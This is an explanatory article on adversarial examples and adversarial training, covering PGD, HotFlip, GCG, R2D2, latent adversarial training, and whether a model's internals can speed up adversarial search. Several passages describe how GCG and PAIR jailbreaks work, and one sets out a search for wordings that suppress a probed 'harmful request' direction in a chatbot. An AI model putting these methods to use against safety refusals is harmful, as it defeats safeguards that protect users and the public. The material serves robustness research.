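# Using a Model's Internals to Find Adversarial Examples Faster, and What This Does for Adversarial Training

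## What are adversarial examples, and how could a model's internals help to find them?

An adversarial example is an input built or chosen to make a machine-learning model fail. It may be a photograph with changes too small to notice that cause an image classifier to mislabel it, or a prompt that gets a chatbot to give instructions it would normally withhold. Developers search for such inputs partly because attackers do, and partly so they can train the model on the ones they find, which is called adversarial training. The search can be slow and expensive. A 2023 list of possible uses for research into the insides of neural networks included the suggestion that knowing something about how a network works might help researchers more quickly find inputs that make it fail.

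The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each of the photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The altered copy looks the same as the original to a human, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints these figures to illustrate the problem.

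Adversarial examples also exist for text. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. The classifier labeled a sentence about the "mood of optimism" in Soweto, a South African township, as world news with 57% confidence. Changing one letter, so that "mood" became "mooP", made it label the sentence as science and technology with 95% confidence. People were much less affected by such edits. The median accuracy of paid annotators was 87.49% on clean stories and 85.71% on altered ones.

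Goodfellow and his co-authors used "adversarial examples" to mean ordinary inputs with small, worst-case changes. Later usage is broader. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) defines them as any inputs that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. This includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into complying with harmful requests and need not resemble any harmless original.

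Ordinary noise can also make a model less accurate, but nobody chooses it to fool that model. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added typos, stray spaces and similar noise to standard tests. They found that typos alone lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, by about 2% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. An adversarial search looks for changes that will cause errors. The HotFlip search, which could alter up to a tenth of the characters in a story, made the news classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than nine in ten stories.

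### Adversarial training and the search inside it

Adversarial training is a loop. The developer searches for inputs on which the current model fails, trains the model on them with the correct answers, and searches again, because the retrained model has different weak points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the loop as a single min-max problem. For a training set of $N$ examples it reads:

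$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the weights that training adjusts. The pair $(x_i, y_i)$ is the $i$-th input and its correct label, and the sum divided by $N$ is the average over all the pairs. The original formula instead averages over the whole distribution from which the training set is drawn. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation $\delta_i$ is the change the attacker makes to $x_i$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$.

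In the formula, the maximum over $\delta_i$ is the inner search, in which the attacker looks for the change that most increases the model's loss on a given input. The minimum over $\theta$ is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under the worst change. In practice, the trainer runs the inner search on each batch of data, swaps the original inputs for the harmful versions, and takes an ordinary training step. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the swap for smooth functions when the inner search finds a true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for neural networks, but Mądry and his co-authors found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

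In their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a normally trained network had 99.2% accuracy on clean images but only 6.4% under a simple attack. After adversarial training, the network had 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried that used its gradients. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the adversarially trained network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images but only 45.8% under attack. A normally trained network of the same design reached 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on those images by 7.9 percentage points.

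For the inner search they used projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step of it is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The current version of the input is $x^t$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign, plus or minus, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel that has strayed outside the allowed region back to its edge. (The method climbs the loss. The word "descent" is in the name because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

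For example, suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, and a classifier computes the score $4x_1 - 6x_2 + 5x_3 - 1$ and answers "panda" when the score is above zero. The score here is 0.10, which a logistic function turns into a 52.5% probability of panda. The attacker can move each pixel by at most $\varepsilon = 0.01$, in steps of $\alpha = 0.006$. The correct label is panda, so the loss rises when the score falls, and the gradient of the loss is about (−1.90, 2.85, −2.38). The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so the first step lowers the first pixel, raises the second and lowers the third, to 0.494, 0.406 and 0.294. These values are within the limit, so the projection leaves them unchanged. The score is now 0.01 and the probability 50.2%. A second step would take the pixels to 0.488, 0.412 and 0.288, which is beyond the limit, so the projection pulls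 them back to 0.490, 0.410 and 0.290. The score is now −0.05 and the probability of panda is 48.8%, so the classifier gives the wrong answer.

Each pixel moved by at most 0.01, but the three small effects all pushed the score the same way and added up to 0.01 × (4 + 6 + 5) = 0.15. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this arithmetic explains most of the vulnerability of neural networks, because the networks behave in a largely linear way. If an attacker can change each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$, and the weights have an average size of $m$, the attacker can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$. If an image has 150,000 values and the weights average 0.005, changing each value by 0.01 can shift the score by 7.5. That is enough to take a classifier from 98% sure that the image shows a panda to 98% sure that it shows something else.

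In the toy case, the gradient always points in the same direction. In a deep network it changes as the input moves, so PGD recomputes it at every step, which requires a forward pass (one computation of the output) and a backward pass (one computation of gradients). Goodfellow's own method takes only one step, so it needs far less computation. Training on the examples it produced cut one digit classifier's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when the permitted changes were large, networks trained on single-step examples learned to resist only that kind of example and remained vulnerable to PGD.

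Text needs a different kind of step because a letter can't be changed by a small amount like 0.006. Ebrahimi and colleagues represented each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is, and took the gradient of the loss with respect to that list. To estimate how much the loss would rise if character $a$ were swapped for character $b$, they subtracted the gradient entry for $a$ from the entry for $b$. They could therefore use these estimates to rank every possible swap at every position after one forward and one backward pass, whereas trial and error would need a separate forward pass for each swap.

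PGD and HotFlip are white-box attacks, which can read the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Results from HotFlip let us compare white-box and black-box methods as sources of training data. Before adversarial training, the white-box search succeeded against 98.16% of test stories. Training on examples with random character changes, which need no access to the model, lowered the success rate to 95.63%, while training on HotFlip's own examples lowered it to 69.32%. The test attack was a stronger form of HotFlip, so the comparison somewhat favours training on HotFlip's examples. Still, access to gradients clearly produced more useful examples.

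Black-box search can still find many adversarial examples for modern language models, though. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) had one model propose additions to maths problems, a second, DeepSeek V3, solve the altered problems, and a third judge the answers. With up to 20 attempts per problem, the search produced apparent failures on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of these alterations also worked on the stronger DeepSeek R1. A check by hand found that only about 60% of the 114 still meant the same as the original, so the raw counts overstate the failures. In one real failure, adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives to a question about coin flips changed a correct answer of 7/128 to 7/32.

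### What lies between input and output

A white-box attack has access to everything in the network, but PGD and HotFlip use only the gradient of the final loss. A model's internals are its weights, the numbers it computes between input and output, and any structure researchers can find in them.

A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result, so $h_{\ell+1} = h_{\ell} + f_{\ell}(h_{\ell})$, where $h_\ell$ is the vector before layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ is what the layer computes from it and from some of the information in other tokens' vectors. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, researchers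 can often trace information from the layer that wrote it to the layers that use it.

A single number in such a vector seldom has one clear meaning. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, Anthropic's researchers proposed a better unit, the feature, which corresponds to a pattern across many neurons (the units whose activations make up the vector). In a simple example from the blog post *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, neurons 1 and 3 chair, and neurons 2 and 3 bread. Each pattern is a direction in the space of activations. If the three neurons have activations 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the vector points much closer to the cat direction (1, 1, 0) than to the other two. The dot product of the activations with a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding or subtracting some of that direction strengthens or weakens it.

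One way to find a direction is to train a probe. Researchers collect activations for two groups of inputs, such as true and false statements, and fit a small, usually linear, classifier to tell the groups apart from the activations alone. The classifier's weights are a direction. If the probe does well, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Identifying a circuit is a stronger claim, because a circuit is a subset of the network's components that produces a given behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by altering or removing its parts and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Circuits are central to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal causes, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reviews the methods. The work has moved beyond toy networks to commercial models such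 as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced internal mechanisms for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

These tools are relevant to adversarial examples because outputs don't reliably show how an altered input affects a network. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) points out that a small change in the output may hide a large shift in the activations. A search that uses only the output would miss such an input, even if it was close to causing a failure.

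### The 2023 proposal

The suggestion that internals could speed up the search comes from Jenny Nitishinskaya's post *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), based on a session she ran at a workshop for AI researchers that summer. The post lists eleven ways in which work on internals might make AI safer, which she offered as starting points for discussion without endorsing any of them. "Finding adversarial examples" is the fourth and takes up three short paragraphs.

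She describes the safety benefit as indirect. Knowing a model's internals speeds up the search for adversarial examples, which speeds up adversarial training, which is supposed to make the model safer. She also lists auditing as a use, which involves no training. By an audit she means checking whether a model that does well on every training example has learned the right thing, and an adversarial example is one sign that it has not. The next entry on her list is relaxed adversarial training, for cases where nobody can construct an input that triggers the bad behaviour. It may then be enough to describe a situation in which the model would plausibly behave badly, and internals may be necessary to judge whether it would.

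Nitishinskaya knew that white-box attacks were common, but in her view attacks that "blindly backprop through the network" do not really use its internals. By contrast, *destroR* (2025), a paper on attacks against Bangla text classifiers, describes white-box attacks in general as exploiting model internals and gives HotFlip as an example. In a literal sense that is right, since backpropagation carries the gradient through every layer back to the input. But a person can run PGD on a network knowing only that it has gradients.

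Suppose instead that a probe has found a direction $v$ in the residual stream of a chatbot that is strongly present when a request is harmful. An attacker can now search for a wording that makes $v$'s dot product with the activation, $v \cdot h$, small, and check the output only at the end. The search still uses backpropagation, but its target comes from something the attacker has learned about this particular network. A known circuit could also suggest which words are worth changing. A search counts as using the model's internals if it uses any fact about the network's activations, features or circuits beyond the gradient of its output loss. Some methods are still hard to classify. *destroR* notes that many text attacks decide which words to replace using attribution tools, which estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction. These estimates give some information about the network's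 computation on one input, but only at a shallow level.

People can also use a model's internals without understanding them. Nitishinskaya wrote "model internals" in her title because "interpretability" suggests a person who interprets, and some uses don't need one. For example, someone might notice that a low-level regularity in the activations leads to adversarial examples without knowing why. A program could also compute the direction $v$ and run the search without anyone looking at either. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda similarly counts work with internals among his field's strengths, even when its purpose is not interpretability.

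Her other example of a search without understanding poses a stronger challenge to the proposal. Developers can train a second model as the adversary, as researchers had done for the game of Go, without knowing anything about the target's internals. In *Seirênes* (2026), a recent example, the adversary learns to write hints that mislead a model solving maths problems, typically by starting with a valid step and then adding a false one. The hints also lowered the scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not involved in the training. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) makes the more general objection that anything one wants to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it. This objection has some force for adversarial examples, because blind gradient searches and trained adversaries already find plenty of them. A search that uses internals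 would answer it by finding the same failures with less computation, or by finding failures that the other methods miss.

At the time, Nitishinskaya knew of people who had occasionally constructed adversarial examples to check an interpretability finding, but she knew of nobody who had used the approach to measure or improve a model's robustness. Such work is still needed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes language models as still vulnerable to jailbreaks, lists larger-scale adversarial training among the remedies, and reports that red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures before release, regularly misses them.

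Whether the proposal can help depends on three questions. Does knowledge of the internals make the search faster, even counting the time it takes to gain that knowledge? If so, does training on the results make models more robust to attacks they weren't trained on, or only to the kind of attack that the search produces? And what does an auditor learn from an adversarial example, or from a search that finds none?

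## What makes adversarial training slow, and what speeds it up without understanding the model?

Ordinary training runs one forward pass and one backward pass on each batch of data, then updates the weights. Adversarial training adds the inner search, in which every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that a search of $K$ steps followed by one update therefore takes about $K+1$ passes of each kind. With $K = 10$, that is 11 forward and 11 backward passes, or about eleven times the computation of ordinary training.

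Measured times roughly match the rule. In *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), training once through the CIFAR10 images took 104.94 seconds with a seven-step search and 13.08 seconds with a single forward and backward pass per batch, which gives the predicted ratio of 8.0. *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Bhat, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reports that PGD slows training on MNIST by a factor of roughly 40. It also notes that extra processors can't shorten the search on a single batch, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

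### Why searching over tokens costs more

Tokens can't change by tiny amounts, so PGD doesn't work on them directly. Gradient estimates like HotFlip's can rank the possible token swaps, but a gradient is only reliable for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The swap with the best estimate may therefore have little effect.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used token-level attack on language models, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. The attack adds a string of tokens to the prompt and changes one of them at each step. Each step computes the gradient once, uses it to pick the most promising replacements for each added token (256 per position in a typical setup), and draws a random sample from them. It then runs a forward pass on each sampled candidate to measure the actual loss, and makes the best swap. So one step can take hundreds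 of forward passes.

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), a 2024 method, trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests that GCG has altered. It keeps a pool of these requests and keeps improving them during training. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) count 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes for each R2D2 training step. Those numbers fit five search steps that each test 512 candidates, plus one update. The search would take 5 × (1 + 512) = 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, and the update would add one of each.

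PGD becomes usable again if the search changes vectors instead of tokens. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, and latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations deeper in the network. Yu and colleagues count 11 forward and 11 backward passes for each method.

### Passes, operations and time

Counting passes ignores that some take more computation than others. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead counts FLOPs, which are individual arithmetic operations. For a model with $N$ parameters that processes $D$ tokens, a forward pass takes about $2ND$ operations. A backward pass takes about $2ND$ if it finds only the gradient for the input, and about $4ND$ if it also finds the gradients for the weights. A PGD step therefore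 takes $4ND$ and a weight update takes $6ND$. A ten-step search plus an update takes $46ND$, which is 7.7 times as much as ordinary training, rather than the 11 times found by counting passes.

Methods can rank differently under the two measures. Suppose one method takes seven PGD steps and then updates the weights, while another runs six rounds and updates the weights in each. The first uses 16 passes and the second uses 12, but the first needs $7 \times 4 + 6 = 34$ units of $ND$ and the second needs $6 \times 6 = 36$. Pass counts also don't reflect savings from passes that cover only some of the layers or run through a smaller copy of the model.

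How much more compute R2D2 needs than LAT depends heavily on how R2D2 is run and what is measured. By Yu and colleagues' count, R2D2 takes about 117 times as many passes as LAT. He and colleagues estimate 3,750 trillion operations per step for R2D2 on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and 167 trillion for LAT, a ratio of 22. On the much smaller Pythia-1.4B, the ratio is under 6. Their version of R2D2 attacks 200 examples between rounds of training and spreads the compute for that search over all the examples it then trains on, which lowers the compute per training step.

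Neither measure is the same as running time. He and colleagues developed a variant of LAT that they estimate needed 41% fewer operations than LAT on Qwen2.5-3B, but it ran only 12.7% faster. They attribute the difference to fixed overheads, such as launching and synchronising work on the GPU.

### How much a faster search can save

Suppose the inner search accounts for a share $f$ of the total cost of training, and some discovery makes it $s$ times faster. Take the original total cost as 1. The rest of training still costs $1-f$, and the search now costs $f/s$, so training becomes

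$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. As $s$ grows without limit, the gain approaches $1/(1-f)$, which is what one would get from a search that cost nothing at all.

He and colleagues estimate that an eight-step search takes about two-thirds of the computation in LAT. With $f = 2/3$, even a search that took no computation would make training only three times faster. A faster search could speed up R2D2 far more, because the training itself, apart from the search, took less than 3% of the operations in the R2D2 runs. The table gives the gain for these and two other cases.

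| Method | Share of cost spent on search | Gain if search is 2× faster | Gain if search is 10× faster | Gain if search is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack (by passes) | 1/2 | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| LAT, 8 steps (by FLOPs) | 2/3 | 1.5× | 2.5× | 3× |
| PGD, 10 steps (by passes) | 10/11 | 1.8× | 5.5× | 11× |
| R2D2 (by FLOPs) | at least 0.97 | 1.9× | 7.9× | 33× or more |

The formula leaves out the compute needed to learn about the model's internals. If this takes a fraction $c$ of the original training compute, the denominator becomes $(1-f) + f/s + c$. For LAT with a search that takes no compute and $c = 1/3$, the overall speedup falls from 3 to 1.5. If training changes the relevant features, so that the developer has to find them again after every few updates, $c$ has to be counted more than once.

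The formula also assumes that the number of updates stays the same, but a method with faster updates may need more of them and can lose its advantage. To reach 45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR10, Wong and colleagues needed 10 epochs (runs through the data) with a seven-step search, 15 with a single-step search, and 80 with a third method, which had the fastest epochs.

### Fewer steps and recycled gradients

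The obvious way to save time is to search for adversarial examples in fewer steps. Bhat and colleagues found that on MNIST this works up to a point. Networks they trained with eight-step searches withstood attacks of up to 128 steps, but those trained with four-step searches only appeared to be robust. One four-step network classified 99.98% of images correctly under a four-step attack on itself, but only 54.18% when the images came from the same kind of attack on the eight-step network. The four-step network still had adversarial examples, but its own gradients no longer led to them, a problem called gradient masking. By choosing a moderate number of steps and running the search on separate GPUs from the training, Bhat and colleagues cut the training time from 4 hours to 9 minutes. Part of the speedup came from using more hardware at once, so the total computation fell by less.

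Shafahi and colleagues found a way to run the search with almost no extra computation. The backward pass that computes the gradients for the weights can also compute the gradient for the input, so their "free" adversarial training updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time. Each pass gives only one search step, so the method repeats each batch $m$ times in a row and divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of passes the same. On CIFAR10 with $m = 8$, training took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for training with a seven-step PGD search and 780 for ordinary training. Accuracy under a 20-step attack was 46.82%, slightly above the 45.84% of the PGD-trained network. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the method produced a model with 40% accuracy under PGD attack in two days on four GPUs, while earlier attempts at that scale had used 53 and 128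 GPUs.

### YOPO and the first layer

A month later, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, made most of the search steps cheap by confining them to the first layer. Their method, YOPO, starts from the fact that a change to the input can affect the rest of the network only through the first layer's output. Write $f_0$ for the first layer and $\delta$ for the perturbation. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD needs is

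$$\nabla_\delta L = p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x + \delta)$$

where $p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Finding $p$ takes a forward and a backward pass through the entire network. The other factor involves a single layer and costs very little.

PGD recomputes both factors at every step. YOPO computes $p$, then holds it fixed for $n$ steps while it updates $\delta$ through the first layer alone. It does this $m$ times. With $m = 5$ and $n = 3$, it updates the perturbation 15 times using about five full passes in each direction. The fixed $p$ becomes slightly out of date as $\delta$ changes, but this matters little over three small steps. YOPO also uses the perturbation from each of the five stages in the weight update, whereas PGD uses only the last.

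On a large CIFAR10 network, training with YOPO took 476 minutes and training with a ten-step PGD search took 2,713. Accuracy under a 20-step attack was 47.98% with YOPO and 47.04% with PGD. Free training took 667 minutes in the same comparison and reached 47.00%, although Shafahi and colleagues later got 48.03% from it on the same kind of network with different settings. Zhang and colleagues observe that free training is essentially YOPO with $n = 1$, except that free training updates the weights after every pass and YOPO updates them only after it finishes the batch.

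YOPO exploits the structure of neural networks, as Zhang and colleagues say, but it doesn't use anything that a particular network has learned. It relies on the input reaching the later layers only through the first one, which is true before training begins and regardless of the task. The quantity $p$ is an intermediate result of backpropagating the output loss, so YOPO doesn't count as using the internals. It still made training more than five times faster with knowledge that takes no work to acquire ($c = 0$), and anyone who studies a network's learned features to speed up the search has to do better than that.

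### Single-step attacks and their sudden collapse

Wong and colleagues trained networks with Goodfellow's single-step attack, which most researchers had dismissed as a training method. When the attack started from the original image, as Goodfellow's had, the trained network had 85.18% accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images and 0.00% under PGD. Starting from a random point within the permitted region raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%, and also lengthening the step to 1.25 times the limit $\varepsilon$ raised it to 46.06%. With a step of twice $\varepsilon$, accuracy under PGD fell back to 0.00%.

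Wong and colleagues reached 45% accuracy under attack in about 6 minutes with a single-step search. Mądry's original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, but most of the difference came from Wong and colleagues' use of a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises and then falls. With the same changes, seven-step PGD took 17.5 minutes and free training took 17.4. The single-step search was therefore less than three times faster than PGD, and free training was about as fast as PGD. PGD was still the better method for a developer with more time, because after 69 minutes it reached 50.69%, which none of the single-step runs matched. A claim that using a model's internals speeds up adversarial training should likewise be tested against a baseline with all the ordinary engineering improvements.

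The drop to zero, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, happens abruptly mid-training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a run in which accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch, while the network still resisted the single-step attack used in training. In a run with more frequent checkpoints, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same batches, the cosine similarity between the single-step attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. The single-step attack had stopped finding harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86%, so testing with that attack would have missed the problem.

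Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Moving from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69–77% of the robustness, so training has almost no signal to reverse the drift. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the collapse to a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is in the input, and attributes it to the narrow range of directions that a single-step attack produces. Both explanations could be right, since the narrow attack may be why the drift barely changes the loss.

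### The methods to beat

Researchers have since proposed many ways to prevent the collapse. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast methods, using the same network for each dataset, the same training schedule and no extra data. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The table shows the averages of three runs for PGD, LIET (a strong recent method) and the two older methods. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder image sets, with 100 and 200 classes.

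| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% in 7,027 s | 26.90% in 7,015 s | 19.77% in 28,573 s |
| LIET (2025), single-step | 49.99% in 2,605 s | 26.64% in 2,344 s | 19.88% in 11,463 s |
| Single-step with random start (2020) | 43.09% in 1,902 s | 21.42% in 2,066 s | 16.33% in 8,129 s |
| Free (2019) | 44.34% in 1,979 s | 21.76% in 1,981 s | 13.51% in 8,293 s |

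LIET prevents the collapse by removing label information during training. It makes models about as robust as PGD training does, in 33–40% of the time. The methods of 2019 and 2020 are a little faster, but their models are much less robust.

Pan's own method does slightly better, and using it doesn't require knowing what any neuron in the network represents. It keeps a running average of the weights, tests the network against a ten-step attack after each epoch, and resets the weights to the average if robustness has dropped too far. The reset reduced the share of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to zero. The method reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, where it beat multi-step PGD with about half the computation. On Tiny-ImageNet it beat the best earlier fast method by 0.59 percentage points.

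For image classifiers, then, little compute is left to save. In single-step adversarial training, the search takes about half of the passes, so knowledge of the internals could at most double the speed, and only if it eliminated the search and took no compute to obtain or use.

Adversarial training has more room for speedup in language models, but there too a generic method has already achieved much of it. CAT replaces the token search with PGD on the embeddings and needs no knowledge of what the model has learned. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with CAT, GCG attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time, compared with 22.5% after training with R2D2, which takes more than a hundred times as many passes. On Mistral-7B, GCG succeeded slightly less often after CAT (19.9%) than after R2D2 (22.7%), but PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, succeeded more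 often after CAT (45.7%) than after R2D2 (39.5%).

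## Why can looking inside a network make an automated search faster?

The time an automated search takes depends on how many steps each attempt needs, how much computation each step takes, and how many attempts fail before one succeeds. Looking inside the network could reduce all three. An inner layer may give the search a clear direction where the output gives almost none, or it may offer a simpler target. If the target is in an inner layer, the search can skip computing the layers after it. The network's internals may also show which of many possible mistakes is easiest to cause. Researchers have tested most of these ideas on image classifiers, usually by attacking trained networks rather than training new ones.

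### When the output's gradient is nearly flat

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. When it is almost certain of its answer, small changes to the input barely alter the probabilities. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability), is then close to zero. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, give a formula that shows why:

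$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i - (1 - p_y)\nabla_x z_y$$

Here $z_i$ and $p_i$ are the logit and the probability of class $i$, and $y$ is the correct class. As $p_y$ approaches 1, the other probabilities approach 0, so every term shrinks.

A tiny network shows the problem. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.3$. The first layer has one hidden unit, which computes $h = x_1 - x_2 = 0.4$. The second layer computes the logit $z = 100h - 20 = 20$, and a logistic function turns this into the probability that the image shows a panda. The probability that it shows anything else is about 2 in a billion. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.12, in steps of 0.04.

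The gradient of the loss is about (−0.0000002, 0.0000002). PGD uses only the signs of these numbers, so their small size wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic. But a program that stores the probability $p$ as a 32-bit floating-point number rounds it to exactly 1. It then computes both $1 - p$ and the gradient as zero, so PGD leaves the pixels unchanged.

The hidden unit does not have this problem. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is (1, −1), so the attacker lowers $h$ by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. After three steps the pixels are 0.58 and 0.42, $h$ is 0.16, the logit is −4, and the probability of panda is 1.8%.

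However, the attacker could have done this without looking at the hidden unit. The gradient of the logit is (100, −100), which has the same signs, so an attack on the logit takes the same three steps and gets the same result. Strong attacks commonly use losses based on logits for this reason, such as the margin loss, $z_{max} - z_y$, where $z_{max}$ is the highest logit of any wrong class. Its gradient is $\nabla_x z_{max} - \nabla_x z_y$, which has no probabilities to shrink it. A search that uses internals should be compared with attacks that already use such losses. Otherwise, the comparison may only show that the search avoids a rounding problem.

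A hidden unit gives a real advantage when the logit is also flat. Suppose the second layer instead computes $z = 4 - 200\max(0,\, 0.2 - h)$. When $h$ is above 0.2, the logit is exactly 4 and its gradient is zero, so an attack on the logit that starts from the original image makes no progress. An attack that starts from a random point in the permitted region has a 1 in 72 chance of starting where the logit has a slope. An attacker who knows that a low $h$ causes the failure can take the same three steps as before and reach a logit of −4 on the first attempt.

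### Smaller targets and shorter passes

Attacks on a chatbot's output commonly try to make its answer start with particular words, so they make progress only when several tokens in a row become more likely. If a probe has found a relevant direction $v$ in the activations $h$, the attack can instead aim to change a single number, $v \cdot h$. Any input that moves this number far enough counts as a success, however the model words its answer. The attack still has as many inputs to search, and each gradient takes about as much computation as before. The search gets faster only because more inputs count as successes, and only if the number predicts the model's behavior well.

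If the target is in a middle layer, each step can also take less computation. Suppose a network has 12 layers that take equal amounts of computation, and the target is the output of the fourth. A ten-step search through the whole network takes 20 passes. Stopping at the fourth layer reduces this to the equivalent of 6.7 full passes. A full forward pass to check the final output brings the total to 7.7, so the search is about 2.6 times as fast.

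But the search then ignores the last eight layers, which may undo the change. Aiming at a later layer reduces this risk but saves less time. With a target in the tenth layer, the same search would be only 1.13 times faster.

### LAFEAT: attacking through intermediate layers

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh et al., 2019) found that adversarially trained networks resisted changes to the input but remained highly vulnerable to changes in the activations of their intermediate layers. The researchers designed an attack on the input that exploits this weakness, but it performed only about as well as PGD.

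Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) did better in *LAFEAT* by first learning what a network's layers encode. They froze the network and attached a small classifier to each block of layers. Much like a probe, each classifier averages each of the block's features over the whole image and applies one linear layer to the averages. They trained these classifiers on the ordinary training images and then chose one block to attack, usually the second-to-last.

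At each step, LAFEAT combines the network's own logits, $z_{out}$, with those of the inner classifier, $z_{in}$:

$$z = (1-w)\,\frac{z_{out}}{\sigma_{out}} + w\,\frac{z_{in}}{\sigma_{in}}$$

Each $\sigma$ is the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest other logit, and $w$ is the weight on the inner classifier. Dividing by the gap prevents the rounding problem described above. The scaled gap is 1 no matter how certain the network is, so the correct class gets a probability of at most 73%.

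The attack follows the gradient of the combined loss as PGD does, with momentum and steps that shrink over time. If the inner classifier gives a wrong answer, the attack uses only the output. It tries several values of $w$ and also targets each wrong class in turn. Every step uses the output, so LAFEAT can't save time by stopping the computation at an inner layer, and any gain in speed has to come from needing fewer steps.

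Yu, Gao and Xu tested the attack on 20 published defences for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100, and it lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 24. The table shows accuracy under attack for six of the CIFAR-10 defences.

| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.98% |
| YOPO | 46.15% | 44.83% | 44.73% |
| Single-step with random start | 46.44% | 43.41% | 43.29% |
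| Adversarial interpolation | 73.13% | 36.45% | 35.24% |
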